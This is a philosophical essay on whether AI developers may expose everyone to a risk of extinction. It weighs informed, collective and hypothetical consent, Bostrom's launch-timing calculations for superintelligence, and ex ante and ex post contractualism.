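Vetoes are also worth money. If a new model would bring its developer $1 trillion, an equal split would give each person $125. But the last person to sign could demand much more, because the developer would get nothing without her signature, so everyone has a reason to sign last. A hundred people who each held out for $10 billion would use up the whole trillion. The developer could not easily distinguish them from people who were afraid, because both groups would refuse to sign. The veto would benefit patient, hard bargainers as much as it protected anyone from danger.

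One could object that an individual veto, the first horn of Hansson's dilemma, is less of a problem for extinction risks than for ordinary ones. A veto that covered only projects with a real chance of killing everyone would not have stopped railways or vaccines. If it stopped superintelligence, some people would consider that the right result. But one person could also veto a mission to deflect an asteroid because it had a small chance of making the impact worse. And somebody would have to decide what counts as a real chance because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has some minute probability of setting off a global catastrophe.

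Hansson's more important complaint is that informed consent lets the public accept or reject a finished plan but not help shape the alternatives. If a developer asked the world to vote yes or no on its next general model, nobody could vote for Yampolskiy's preferred alternative of training powerful systems for single tasks, such as predicting how proteins fold.

### Consent to changing the climate

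The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied to Hansson in 2009 that consent does not have to mean a veto. He argued that a veto is appropriate in some collective decisions, and that in the others each person's power should depend on how much she has at stake. A family whose only field would be flooded by a reservoir should have more say than a household that would save a little on electricity. A landowner should not be able to veto the use of land he has no use for if other people need it to survive.

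This is a sensible way to decide about a reservoir, but it does not help much with the risk of extinction. Everyone's life is at stake, so either everyone gets a veto, which brings back Hansson's problem, or everyone gets roughly equal power short of a veto, which looks like an ordinary vote. It is also doubtful that someone who was outvoted has consented, however fairly the organisers weighted her vote.

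Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is probably the closest comparison. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and nobody could opt out of the results. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for this research, researchers should still notify and consult the people affected and ideally obtain their prior informed consent.

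Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* finds this kind of explicit consent practically impossible. Researchers could not ask everyone or expect everyone to agree, and they could not ask future generations at all. The researchers would also be uncertain about much of what they had to explain. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whose work Wong discusses, recommended informed consent in 2009. By 2013 they had rejected it for geoengineering and argued instead for decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their rights.

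Wong still considers consent relevant, and he distinguishes three kinds. Explicit consent is stated directly, implied consent is inferred by others from how people behave in similar situations, and hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The kind a person finds sufficient depends on her politics. Supporters of participatory democracy tend to insist on explicit consent, while people who prefer to leave decisions to elected representatives may accept less.

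Wong is right that people's politics affect what they will accept. But someone who lets a parliament decide for her mainly believes that parliament has the authority to decide, and calling this consent makes it easy to forget the people who said no. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue more directly, in *Earned Consent*, that consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and that others can override it. Their premise is that the climate crisis is worsening and too little is being done about it. An AI developer who wanted to use their argument would have to show that holding back was similarly dangerous.

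Parts of the ideal of informed consent still apply even if nobody can veto the whole project. A nurse drawing blood does not have to explain every remote risk of the needle, but she may not lie about it or hold down a patient who refuses. Similarly, a developer that cannot ask everyone's permission must still not mislead people about the danger. It can also ask permission from people who can refuse, and Hansson accepts that informed consent may suit a company's dealings with its own employees and customers. Researchers who run emergency trials without consent still owe their patients an explanation afterwards, and a developer owes at least an explanation to outsiders its system has harmed.

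### Using AI as a form of consent

Customers might seem to have agreed already, since they choose to use chatbots, many pay for them, and nearly all have clicked to accept some terms. According to the Daily Maverick column that quotes Harris, the usual reason for not holding referendums on products is that companies build them and buyers decide whether they are worth the price. Some risk theorists have gone further and treated market behaviour as evidence of how much danger people accept. If people buy cars that carry a certain risk of death, perhaps they have implicitly accepted other technologies with a similar risk.

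Wong gives several reasons for doubting this kind of inference. It needs an objective measure of whether two technologies are equally risky, and none is available for geoengineering. It also assumes that people apply the same values in a shop as elsewhere, and that these values don't change. In practice, experts would end up deciding what everyone else had agreed to.

Even without these problems, using a product is different from accepting the development of its successors. A woman who asks a chatbot to draft a letter accepts that the draft may contain mistakes, and perhaps that the company will store what she types. Her consent covers the service as described, but not the training of a far more capable model two years later, which the terms probably did not mention and the company could not have described. Bioethicists are usually wary of such open-ended permission even when a patient gives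 it deliberately. American rules let blood donors authorise the use of their samples in any future trial, but donors must give this permission explicitly, and they risk only a sample.

A subscriber helps to pay for the next model, but contributing to a danger does not mean agreeing to suffer it. People who buy petrol, for example, contribute to climate change without consenting to have their homes flooded. The subscriber can still object to the risk, although she bears a small part of the responsibility for it and her complaint may sound less convincing than her neighbour's.

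Someone who wanted to refuse the risk from AI could cancel her subscription to an AI service, but she would be just as exposed the next day. Silence or ordinary behaviour can count as agreement when people know what it signifies and can easily do otherwise, as when a patient holds out her arm to a nurse with a needle. Carrying on as usual does not count as agreement if a person has no way to refuse.

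Some people also have little choice about using AI. A translator whose clients will pay only for corrected machine translations may use the software every day and still wish nobody had invented it. The argument from use does not apply at all to a farmer who has never used a chatbot. Customers can waive only their own claims, so no number of them could waive his.

### From individual to collective consent

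Häggström gives up on individual informed consent for these reasons, but he thinks companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". His grounds include more than the risk of extinction. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects them to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people without a clear democratic decision. Such a decision would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and he saw neither in August 2025.

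Others have proposed collective consent without elections. Downes's *When One Affects Many* summarises Anouk Ruhaak's argument about personal data, where one person's consent often affects many others. Someone who uploads her address book, for example, gives away her friends' phone numbers. Ruhaak would hand the decision to a fiduciary, a person or body with a legal duty to look after the interests of those it represents. Unlike individuals, a fiduciary could read the technical evidence and bargain with a developer. But people would need a way to choose and dismiss it, or it would be another decision-maker they had not chosen.

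Neither an election nor a fiduciary gives each person the power to waive or keep her own claim. A voter on the losing side has not agreed to the result, even though she had a say in it. If the result still binds her, that is because the majority has authority over her, and a majority's authority to accept a risk of death on behalf of a minority needs a separate defence. Collective consent would also have to be consent to something specific. In his Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley wants to put AI to a vote but admits he has no idea what question would be on the ballot. A vote on one model would not cover a more dangerous successor, and a vote on AI in general would come close to the open-ended permission that doctors are reluctant to accept from a single patient.

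## Would people agree if asked? The argument from expected benefit

A developer that cannot ask eight billion people for permission might appeal to hypothetical consent, arguing that they would agree if they were asked and reasoned well. With AI, the main reason to expect agreement is that people stand to gain. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how large a risk the gain could outweigh. He concludes that even a high risk is often worth taking, which shocked some readers because he is well known for warning about human extinction.

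### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with humanity. Bostrom rejects the comparison because humanity is already in danger, unlike a housemate who is safe asleep in bed until someone points a revolver at her. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine changes radically.

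He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery she can expect to live for some months, and her small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Superintelligence might similarly cure diseases and reverse ageing, so deciding never to build it would also lead to deaths.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than about 30. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If x is the chance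 that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. At the 10% risk that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers a minimum, the average person could expect 1,260 more years instead of 40.

The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition works because someone with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m more years on average. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

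The 97% follows almost entirely from the assumption that success makes the rest of life 35 times as long, and is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Someone who doubts this assumption can lower the figure, but it stays high unless the doubt is strong. Suppose a launch that kills nobody has only a 10% chance of bringing the 1,400 years and otherwise changes nothing. Life expectancy after such a launch is then 176 years, and the limit is 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit drops to 25%.

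### Launching later

Nobody really has to choose between now and never. A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Launching becomes better than waiting once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

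where r measures how fast the risk falls (for a yearly fall of g, r = −ln(1 − g)). These are the results for a risk that starts at 50%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace, and most of these are shorter than ten years. Waits are shorter when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime.

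These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the real death rate is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year). Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, but the model spreads their deaths evenly over time, so it overstates how many would die during a short delay. With the real death rate, the launch threshold in the 10% row would be about 6% instead of 19%, though it would rise as today's population aged.

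Bostrom then adds other features of how people value their lives. If they care 3% less about each successive year, the wait in the 10% row grows from 9.4 years to 11.3, because distant centuries count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years.

Extra years may also be worth less the more of them a person already has. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. This makes his model slightly more cautious. In the simple choice between now and never, it would lower the limit from 97% to about 93%.

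The more elaborate models separate the time it takes to build a superintelligence from a deliberate pause before deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause could show whether to launch or keep working. The tests he models can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. He also points out that tests are useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

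Bostrom's calculations count only people who are alive today, and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly run pause, for example, might push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Philosophers often do this, and it is legitimate. But Häggström has a point about the tone of Bostrom's paper, since a reader in government is more likely to remember the surgery and harbour metaphors than the restriction.

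### From better prospects to permission

Bostrom stops at the claim that launching could improve people's prospects. To reach the conclusion that a developer may launch, someone would have to add several steps:

1. Launching superintelligence would improve the prospects of every living person.
2. If an act improves everyone's prospects, it is better than the alternative.
3. People who reasoned well would agree to an act that is better in this way.
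4. An act that everyone would agree to is permissible, even if nobody has asked them.

Economists and philosophers call the second step the *ex ante* Pareto principle. *Ex ante* means judging an act by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, rather than by what actually happens to them (*ex post*).

### Old and young

Bostrom's own section on distribution casts doubt on the first step, because 40 years is an average. Take a sick man who has five years left on average and a healthy woman of 20 in a rich country. If the only alternative is never launching, both gain from a launch at almost any risk. But suppose the risk is 19% and will fall by a tenth, to about 17%, over the next year. If the developer launches now, each has an 81% chance of surviving the launch. If it waits a year, the woman's chance of living through both the year and the launch rises to about 83%, while the man's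 falls to about 68% because he may well die during the year.

The woman's yearly risk of dying is already as low as Bostrom expects superintelligence to make it. Waiting until she is older therefore does not lower her chance of survival, as long as safety research continues. Launching this year is better for the man and worse for her, so the *ex ante* Pareto principle does not rank the two dates. An average gain across people does not settle the choice either, because she would still be worse off.

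According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and some of them may not live to see a later one. He adds that many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, which would make the best launch date earlier.

The argument is less convincing for the poor. People in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom thinks they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, so they too should want superintelligence sooner. This follows only if they would get the treatments, and the model assumes that everyone would. Someone who would gamble on superintelligence because malaria might kill her would presumably also want a mosquito net, which would lower her risk of dying without any risk of extinction.

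It is also debatable whether the old are worse off than the young. A person who dies at 30 has arguably missed something that a person of 80 has already had. On one version of this idea, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but years beyond that add little. If this view were correct, the best launch date would be significantly later, because the young would have the most to lose and the old would have little to gain.

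He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, but weaker evidence that they would risk it on a dangerous launch.

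People's wishes may also differ from their interests. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her daughter may want an earlier one for her mother's sake. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out. On his account, Häggström, who is 58, should be in more of a hurry than his students, but Häggström finds the push for speed abhorrent.

### Is what improves everyone's prospects always better?

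Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that a launch could be the wrong choice even if it improved everyone's prospects. They imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both a medicine that leaves each with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. Or she can give both a different medicine that will fully preserve one child's sight but leave the other's severely impaired, at 0.65. Each child has an even chance of keeping full sight.

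The risky medicine gives each child an expected value of 0.825, so the *ex ante* Pareto principle favours it. But Teresa thinks it wrong to make one child much worse off so that the other can see perfectly. If she knew which child would lose, she would choose the equal medicine, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, since she already knows she would choose it with full information.

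Their argument applies to some AI catastrophes. Bostrom notes in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch that was certain to kill nine people in ten, chosen at random, and to give the rest 1,400 years each would raise everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Hardly anyone would think this made it right. Someone who knew the victims' names would refuse to launch, whoever the victims were.

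A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone offers each person the same prospects as the lottery, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say explicitly that the argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's fate is the same. A fully informed person would sometimes favour launching and sometimes not, so nobody can know in advance which they would choose. The argument therefore gives no reason to reject the *ex ante* Pareto principle in the case that worries people most. But risking extinction hardly seems better than the lottery, which would at least leave hundreds of millions of people to have children and remember the dead. If it is worse, each person's own life expectancy cannot be all that matters.

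Mahtani (2017) raises another problem for the principle in *The ex ante pareto principle*, arguing that an act's effect on a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. "Maria" may be expected to live for decades and "the next person in this town to die of cancer" for only a short time, yet they may be the same woman. A delay can then improve her prospects under one description and worsen them under the other.

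Even real agreement can be misleading when people have different reasons for it. Mongin (2017) calls this spurious unanimity and denies that it has any moral weight. One person might favour a launch because she thinks the danger is tiny, though she expects only slightly better medicines. Another might think the danger is enormous but favour the launch because he expects it to let him live for a thousand years. Each thinks the other's reason is bad, so their agreement is weak evidence that the launch is a good idea.

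### What a hypothetical agreement is worth

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin is a well-known critic of the argument's last step, which infers what others may do to people from what those people would agree to. His 1973 paper *The Original Position* examined John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

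Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. Telling him that he would have agreed before the game to abandon such a hand is no use, because he didn't agree to it. The first player can argue that abandoning the hand is fair. That may be a good argument, but the imaginary agreement adds nothing to it.

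It also matters when people would have agreed. Dworkin imagines that he did not know the value of his painting on Monday and would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday would not make it fair for a court to force him to sell for $100 on Wednesday. Likewise, the fact that people would accept a launch if they knew nothing about their own age or health would not bind a healthy 20-year-old who knows both.

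Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. The doctor may consider whether the man would accept a transfusion, and if there is every reason to think he would, this helps to justify giving it. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at that moment. AI developers, unlike the doctor, can find out a good deal about what people want, and some people have already said no.

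Häggström suspects that an average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would wonder whether the question was serious. This is a guess, since he offers no survey, but it points to a gap in the model, which measures only how long and how well people live. People also want their children to have children, or want humanity to continue after them, and many may not want to live for centuries at all.

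Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that these people are confused and would want the long life if they thought about it properly. He does not object to all paternalism, but he does object to a kind that could kill everyone. The reply also makes hypothetical consent far too easy to obtain, since anyone who refuses can be said to have reasoned badly.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks a developer should, at a minimum, have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches a superintelligence.

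A defender of Bostrom can answthat a doctor can calculate the odds of an operation without claiming a right to perform it. The calculation helps the patient decide, and Bostrom's could help voters in the same way. This is a good defence of the paper but not of a developer who acts on it. A surgeon may be right that a bypass would give her patient ten more years, but she still has to ask him. If he refuses because he wants to be at his daughter's wedding next month, she may not operate, even if she thinks he is being foolish. The surgery comparison therefore supports the claim that a large risk can be worth taking, but it counts against taking that risk on other people's behalf.

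### Deaths caused by delay

A supporter of an early launch can also object on grounds of consent. Nobody has asked the 62 million people who will die in the coming year whether they accept a delay. If a developer needs people's permission to put them at risk by launching, perhaps a government needs their permission to let them die by delaying the launch.

One answer is that disease, not the delay, kills the people who die while superintelligence is postponed. A company that decides not to build a superintelligence imposes no risk on anyone, just as a woman who never buys a boat does not endanger swimmers. This answer works for the company but less well for a government that bans the technology. A ban is more like stopping someone else's boat from reaching a drowning man. That needs a good justification, which could be the danger that the boat would run over everyone else in the water.

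The strength of the justification depends partly on numbers. A year's delay would result in at most about 62 million deaths, a figure that assumes a successful launch would prevent every death at once, though new treatments would take time to reach people. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. On a simple count of lives, a year of safety work would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it lowered it only to 9.9%. A pause that merely moved the work to a less careful developer would not be worthwhile either.

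Delay would also do less harm if medicine could improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make a much longer wait reasonable. If treatments cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, for example, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to be alive to benefit. He doubts that weaker AI systems would bring such treatments quickly, since new medicines have to go through long trials.

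This is little help to the man with five years left, who may want to take the risk. Doctors sometimes let dying patients try an experimental drug, partly because the drug can harm only the patient who takes it. But the man cannot try superintelligence by himself, because an early launch would also put the 20-year-old at a risk she would rather not take yet. A delay, though, could take away his only chance of a cure.

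## Justifying a risk to each person exposed

The dying man and the healthy 20-year-old each object to the launch date that suits the other, and citing average life expectancy doesn't answer either objection. Contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from objections like theirs. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, a developer who puts everyone at risk must be able to justify, to each person separately, a principle that permits the risk.

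### One complaint at a time

A contractualist tests a principle by comparing the greatest burden it would place on any one person with the greatest such burden under each alternative. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, such as injuring them or taking away control over their own bodies. They cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would place a much greater burden on someone else.

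In an example of Scanlon's, a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television station's transmitter room. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. If we added up their annoyance, it would outweigh Jones's pain once enough people were watching. A contractualist compares Jones with one viewer at a time, so Jones should be rescued however large the audience is. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes a defence of this method from C. S. Lewis, who argues that if two people in a room each have toothache, the total pain may be twice what either feels, but nobody suffers that total.

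The complaints must also rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anyone in the same position would have. A viewer who cares more about football than about his own life would not have a stronger complaint than Jones.

### The man under the flight path

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps him, but contractualism is harder to apply when people face only a chance of harm. Endörfer (2025) shows this in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Jeb is one of ten million people who get nothing from aviation and each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane. If the debris is always fatal, about ten of them will die, and the chance that none will is about 0.005%.

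If contractualists compare the complaint of someone killed by debris from a plane with that of one passenger who would otherwise have to take the train, they have to ban air travel, because death is far worse. The same reasoning would stop most bridge-building, since construction workers die in accidents. Scanlon's first answer was that people need only take reasonable precautions, but precautions rarely reduce expected deaths to zero.

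Contractualists disagree about how to handle this. *Ex post* contractualists look at outcomes. If they know that somebody will die, they count that person's complaint at full strength, even though they can't yet say who it will be. *Ex ante* contractualists discount a harm by how unlikely each person is to suffer it, because they look at people's prospects. On this view, Jeb can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and his complaint is weaker than a passenger's complaint about never flying.

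### A million children

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) tests the two versions on a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of three vaccines can be made. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, independently of the others. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

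About 1,000 children die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. *Ex post* contractualists therefore have to choose Vaccine 1, since a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg. *Ex ante* contractualists rank Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. Rüger illustrates the preference for Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 by valuing full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which makes Vaccine 1 worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 worth 9.99. Vaccine 3 comes last because 1,000 identified children are certain to die, and each has a complaint against that.

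Frick defends Vaccine 2 by starting with one child, Clara. If she were the only patient, anyone who cared about her would choose it. Other children in the same position would not compete with her for anything. If the gamble is justifiable to each child alone, it is hard to see who could object to it when there are a million. Most people also accept vaccination against diseases that don't kill, even when they know that a few children will die of side effects.

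Aaron James and Rahul Kumar also support the *ex ante* version. James points out that we let ambulances ignore traffic rules, though they sometimes hit people, because each of us stands a good chance of needing one. Kumar would permit aviation if airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. James Lenman combines the two versions. He lets the victim object after the accident, but only on the basis of what the other person could have understood about the action beforehand. Jeb's family could then complain that an airline had exposed him to a tiny risk, but not that it had killed him, which would be a much stronger complaint. Scanlon later adopted the *ex ante* version and credited an early draft of Frick's article.

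Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to defend the *ex post* version by letting people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risk they faced. Children who receive Vaccine 1 could then complain of a paralysed leg and of having faced certain paralysis. If the second complaint is strong enough, it justifies choosing Vaccine 2. But that complaint would have to make up the whole difference between a paralysed leg and a death, and Suikkanen allows that when a risk leads to a death, the complaint about the risk may be much weaker than the complaint about the death.

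### Victims without names

The *ex ante* version has its own difficulties. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagines a hundred labourers who are about to till a field with one mine hidden in it. Only you can work the detector, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. Whoever hits the mine will be harmed ten times as badly. On the *ex ante* version, each labourer has only a 1% chance of being that person, so each has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay home. Yet you know that one of them will be badly hurt, and Moreau thinks it makes no difference that you don't know which one.

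Frick replies with the case of Clara. If she had been the only child given Vaccine 2 and had died, she would have had no complaint about the choice. Frick argues that she has none in a mass programme either, even though some other child would have died if she had lived. That death would have happened to someone else in a different outcome, and contractualists are not supposed to add together what happens to different people. This reply is good for the vaccines, where the gamble favours every child. It is less convincing for the mine, because the labourers bear the whole risk and you get the whole benefit of staying indoors.

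Rüger changes the vaccine case slightly. Doctors have tested the children and know that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has erased the names. On Frick's view the vaccine is now permissible, because each child again has a 99.9% chance of living, but it would become impermissible if someone recovered the names. Frick accepts something close to this, since he thinks doctors may go ahead if identifying the 1,000 would cost too much.

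Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, answers Rüger by distinguishing doomed victims from unlucky ones. The children with the wrong genes are doomed from the start, and their complaint counts in full whether or not anyone can identify them. The children who die after taking Vaccine 2 really did have a good chance of surviving. This distinction gives the same answer before and after the computer fault, but it makes the permissibility of a vaccine depend on whether its rare deaths come from inherited genes or random mutations, a consequence Steuwer accepts.

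Whether a person at risk is identified matters most when helping that person uses up money that would save more lives elsewhere. Frick imagines a miner called Jones, who will die underground unless the company pays for an expensive rescue. The same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since certain death gives him a stronger complaint than a difference of two percentage points gives any other miner. But if 1,000 other miners were at risk, the money would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that contractualism goes too far in still favoring Jones, and that other moral principles, such as concern for everyone's total welfare, have to correct it. Rüger calls this ad hoc, because a defender of the *ex post* version could use the same principles to excuse that version's mistakes.

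Health ministries face a similar choice when prevention would save more lives than treating people who already have AIDS. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick asks whether they may still favour treatment. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that the *ex ante* version fits common intuitions about many such choices, but perhaps not all.

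### Choices made in stages

Scanlon originally rejected the *ex ante* version because it could permit rules that look attractive only before people know how they will fare. Suppose a state forces a tiny number of randomly chosen citizens to undergo painful medical experiments. Everyone's prospects might improve, since each person would probably benefit from the discoveries and would be very unlikely to be picked.

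Frick answers with what he calls the decomposition test. If a policy consists of several voluntary acts, each act must be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. The lottery might pass, but strapping an unwilling person to a table would not, because by then she has nothing to gain.

Steuwer applies the test to a Second World War story that its teller could not confirm. In the story, pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would have stayed on the ground. The plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw, but the base rejected it. By take-off, the commanders would have been sending particular men to certain death.

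An AI developer also acts in stages. If its safety tests reveal more danger than it expected, it can't defend the release by saying that everyone's prospects looked good when training began.

### When everyone shares one risk

In most of these cases, some people lose and others gain. An AI catastrophe could instead kill everyone at once. Two hypothetical policies illustrate the difference. Both bring the same benefits to 1,000 people and expose each person to a 1% risk of death, but under one policy the risks are independent, and under the other either all 1,000 people survive or all of them die.

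| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that everyone dies | almost zero | 1% |

An *ex ante* contractualist must treat the policies alike, because each person has the same complaint against both, and what happens to the other 999 does not affect its strength. Both policies are permissible if the benefit to each person is worth a 1% risk of death; otherwise, neither is.

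An *ex post* contractualist has to distinguish independent risks from a shared one. Under independent risks somebody will almost certainly die, and ordinary benefits cannot outweigh that person's complaint, which has nearly its full strength. Under the shared risk there is only a 1% chance that anyone will die, so even the worst-off person's complaint has a hundredth of its full strength, and the policy may be permissible. *Ex post* contractualism, which seemed too strict about aviation, is therefore the more lenient version of contractualism when the risk is that everyone dies together.

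Steuwer reaches this result with a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. *Ex post* contractualists would like to treat policies with the same expected number of deaths alike, but they cannot if they discount complaints in the way just described. They could restore equal treatment by adding the 1,000 small complaints together, but then they would need to explain why the football viewers may not add theirs together against Jones.

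One explanation is that even a small risk of death is serious, whereas missing part of a match is not. Steuwer replies that *ex ante* contractualists could also say this and add up small risks, which would remove a main reason for preferring the *ex post* version.

The *ex post* verdict also depends on how many people a decision covers. If the 1,000 people lived in 100 villages of ten and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one death in a given village would be about 9.6%. Each village might then be allowed to accept a policy that the district government had to forbid, even though each person's risk would be the same in both cases. Steuwer considers this absurd, and it is a serious objection to any view meant to be about justifying acts to individuals.

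Neither version treats the death of a whole community as worse than the same number of separate deaths. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) shows how little weight contractualists can give to small catastrophic risks. In its example, a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would lower each person's risk by only one in two million. Each person's claim to that reduction is trivial compared with a patient's claim to be saved from certain death, so contractualists who refuse to add different people's claims together must choose the patients.

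The same reasoning could excuse a developer. If a release had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000. An *ex post* contractualist might permit that release if the product were moderately useful, yet forbid an equally useful product that was certain to kill one unknown person.

### What a developer could say to each person

*Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that *ex ante* contractualism works only in a few stylised cases that are rare outside philosophy. Extinction from AI resembles those cases in that everyone would share the same fate, but people differ greatly in what they stand to gain from AI.

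An airline can tell Jeb's family that his risk was tiny and that ending air travel would have placed a great burden on other people. If an AI model killed everyone, there would be no winners whose gains could be set against the losses, so the developer would have to justify the release by what each person could have expected from it beforehand. Like Clara's doctor, it would have to be able to tell each person that the gamble was a good one for them.

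A large enough benefit might justify the risk to each person exposed. Few people would accept a 10% risk of death for cheaper goods and better chatbots. If Bostrom is right that a successful launch would add more than a thousand years to the average life, the same risk could look attractive to someone who wants those years.

The developer must also show that there is no safer way to get a similar benefit. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. Waiting a year for further safety work would improve the healthy 20-year-old's chance of survival by about two percentage points, so she can object to a launch this year even if she wants superintelligence eventually.

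But the same wait would lower the dying man's chance by about 13 points, so his complaint is stronger than hers when the two are compared one to one. This would be true even if there were a million people like her for every one like him. Next year someone else would be dying and could make the same complaint, so contractualists could never justify a delay unless the danger was falling fast enough to give the young a stronger complaint.

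Some of them would avoid this by adding complaints together when they are fairly close in strength, as two points and 13 perhaps are. The complaints of billions of young people could then outweigh those of the dying. Others might say that being killed by a company's product gives someone a stronger complaint than dying of a disease the company might have cured. Scanlon allows for this, since he does not measure complaints by welfare alone.

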